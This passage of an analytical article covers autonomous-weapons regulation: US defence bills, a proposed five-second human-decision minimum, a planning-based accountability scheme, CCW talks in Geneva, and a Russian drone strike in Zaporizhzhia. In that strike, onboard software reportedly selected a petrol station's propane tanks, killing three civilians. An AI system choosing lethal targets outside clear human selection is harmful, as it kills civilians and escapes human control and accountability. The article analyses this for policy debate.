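By early December the draft had not become law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version of the act. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicated that the act's contents were still undecided. If the rules fail this time, they have a good chance of returning. The committee took most of them from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and after the November elections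 Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. In September Hegseth ordered work on an Autonomous Warfare Command, due by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Five seconds or the whole engagement

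ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, wants Congress to set a measurable legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against fast attacks would be exempt. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, a supervisor rubber-stamps the machine's choice. The group also wants developers to document a system's training data and known failures before the Pentagon signs a contract.

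A five-second minimum for human decisions is easy to write into law and check in a log, unlike a requirement for "appropriate" judgment. But most of the mistaken decisions in the earlier cases would have met that minimum. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and officers in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name.

The rule's effect would also depend heavily on how the seconds are counted. If eight wingmen request approval together and the pilot gets five seconds for each, the reviews take 40 seconds. If all eight periods run at once, the pilot has about 0.6 seconds per target, and the law is still satisfied. If the weapon fires when the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds, the rule gives the pilot a veto but doesn't require consent. ARI says it wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which suggests it wants consent to be required.

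The documentation that ARI wants might help more than the five seconds, because an operator who knew that a recogniser had not been trained on data from towns would have a reason to distrust its labels there.

Deveraux thinks the debate pays too much attention to the last moments before a strike. He wants the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement, from training and planning to the investigation of mistakes. His plan has four parts:

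- **Certification** would train the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons, and record their qualification.
- **Authority** would specify what a commander must do before using one.
- **Restrictions** would limit the targets and situations, partly through a checklist for each mission.
- **Accountability** would require investigations and a shared record of accidents, like the one the military keeps for flying.

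Under the second part, a lawful planning process run by a trained staff would satisfy the requirement for judgment, and nobody would need to check again before the weapon struck. Deveraux compares this to existing practice with other destructive weapons and cautions against reserving the decision for very senior commanders. As support, he cites older weapons that act without direct supervision, including mines and missile defences.

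The plan fills a gap, because the directive covers how the Pentagon develops autonomous weapons in far more detail than when a commander may use them. It also fits CNA's finding that control has to begin well before a weapon is fired. Its weakness is that even thorough planning can rest on old information, as at Minab. The mission checklist could partly address this by recording the age of the evidence for each target and when approval expires. If a target can move or civilians can enter the area, checking again later would still be better.

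### Two more years in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been discussing whether autonomous weapons need a protocol of their own.

In September 2026 the experts reached consensus on nonbinding elements of a possible instrument. They cover the basic elements of a definition, according to Outlook India (2026). They leave open whether the final instrument will be a treaty or something weaker, Anews reports, and governments had yet to agree on the scope of any binding rules.

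The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. It extended the experts' work through 2027 and 2028. They are to keep developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and to recommend its legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

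The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference did not start negotiations on binding rules at once. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those designed to target people, and to restrict the rest. It is concerned that someone who activates a weapon with only a general description of its targets may not know what it will hit, or when and where, and will then have difficulty protecting civilians who arrive before it strikes.

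More than 95 states supported a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for one. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. China supports negotiations under the convention and says weapons must stay under human control. India prefers rules on these weapons' use and effects to a blanket ban.

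Opponents of new binding rules argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were reportedly among the states that opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Because the convention works by consensus, a few opponents can block what most members want. Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, but a treaty made there might not include the countries with the most advanced weapons.

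The opponents are right that existing law applies, and Article 57 would cover many careless uses of an autonomous weapon. But the article doesn't specify how large an area a person may approve, for how long, or how precisely that person must describe the target. A new instrument could add such limits without banning weapons like Patriot.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's summary, a New York Times investigation found that people directed the drone to the station and AI on board then selected the exact target. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to recognise objects by sight, and they believe the onboard system chose the propane tanks. These findings come from Ukrainian officials, outside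 specialists and forensic work, and Russia has not publicly confirmed them.

The American and Red Cross definitions both depend on who selects the target, and here that depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to strike. The drone was then semi-autonomous, like a missile that steers itself to a truck the pilot picked. If the target was the tanks, and the operator had merely sent the drone to a place where it might find something to attack, the drone was autonomous. The new instrument would have to specify whether a person must choose a district, a building, or an object within the building.

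This distinction may not have mattered much to the people who died. If an operator chose to attack a working petrol station, a person made the worst decision, and the existing rules on distinction and proportionality already apply to it. A treaty that required a person to select every target might have permitted the same strike. The software matters more if the operator expected it to find a military vehicle there and it selected the station's fuel tanks instead.

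The wreckage also shows how hard it would be to verify a rule about human choice. A computer that can recognise propane tanks might act on its own or wait for an operator to confirm the target, and the hardware could look the same either way. Ukraine's defence ministry says the operator of its own new interceptor drones selects the incoming drone and orders the attack before the software takes over. Outsiders could not confirm that from the aircraft alone. They would need a record of who selected each target and when, like the records the Senate committee wants American systems to keep.

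Any definition also has to account for targets that contain people. The Red Cross would ban weapons designed to target humans, but a missile that recognises fighter aircraft is designed to hit a machine with a pilot inside. If the ban covers only weapons that recognise people directly, an uncrewed wingman cleared to attack fighters in a block of sky would be restricted rather than banned. The restrictions would then have to specify how long the clearance lasts and what the pilot giving it must know about the other aircraft there.
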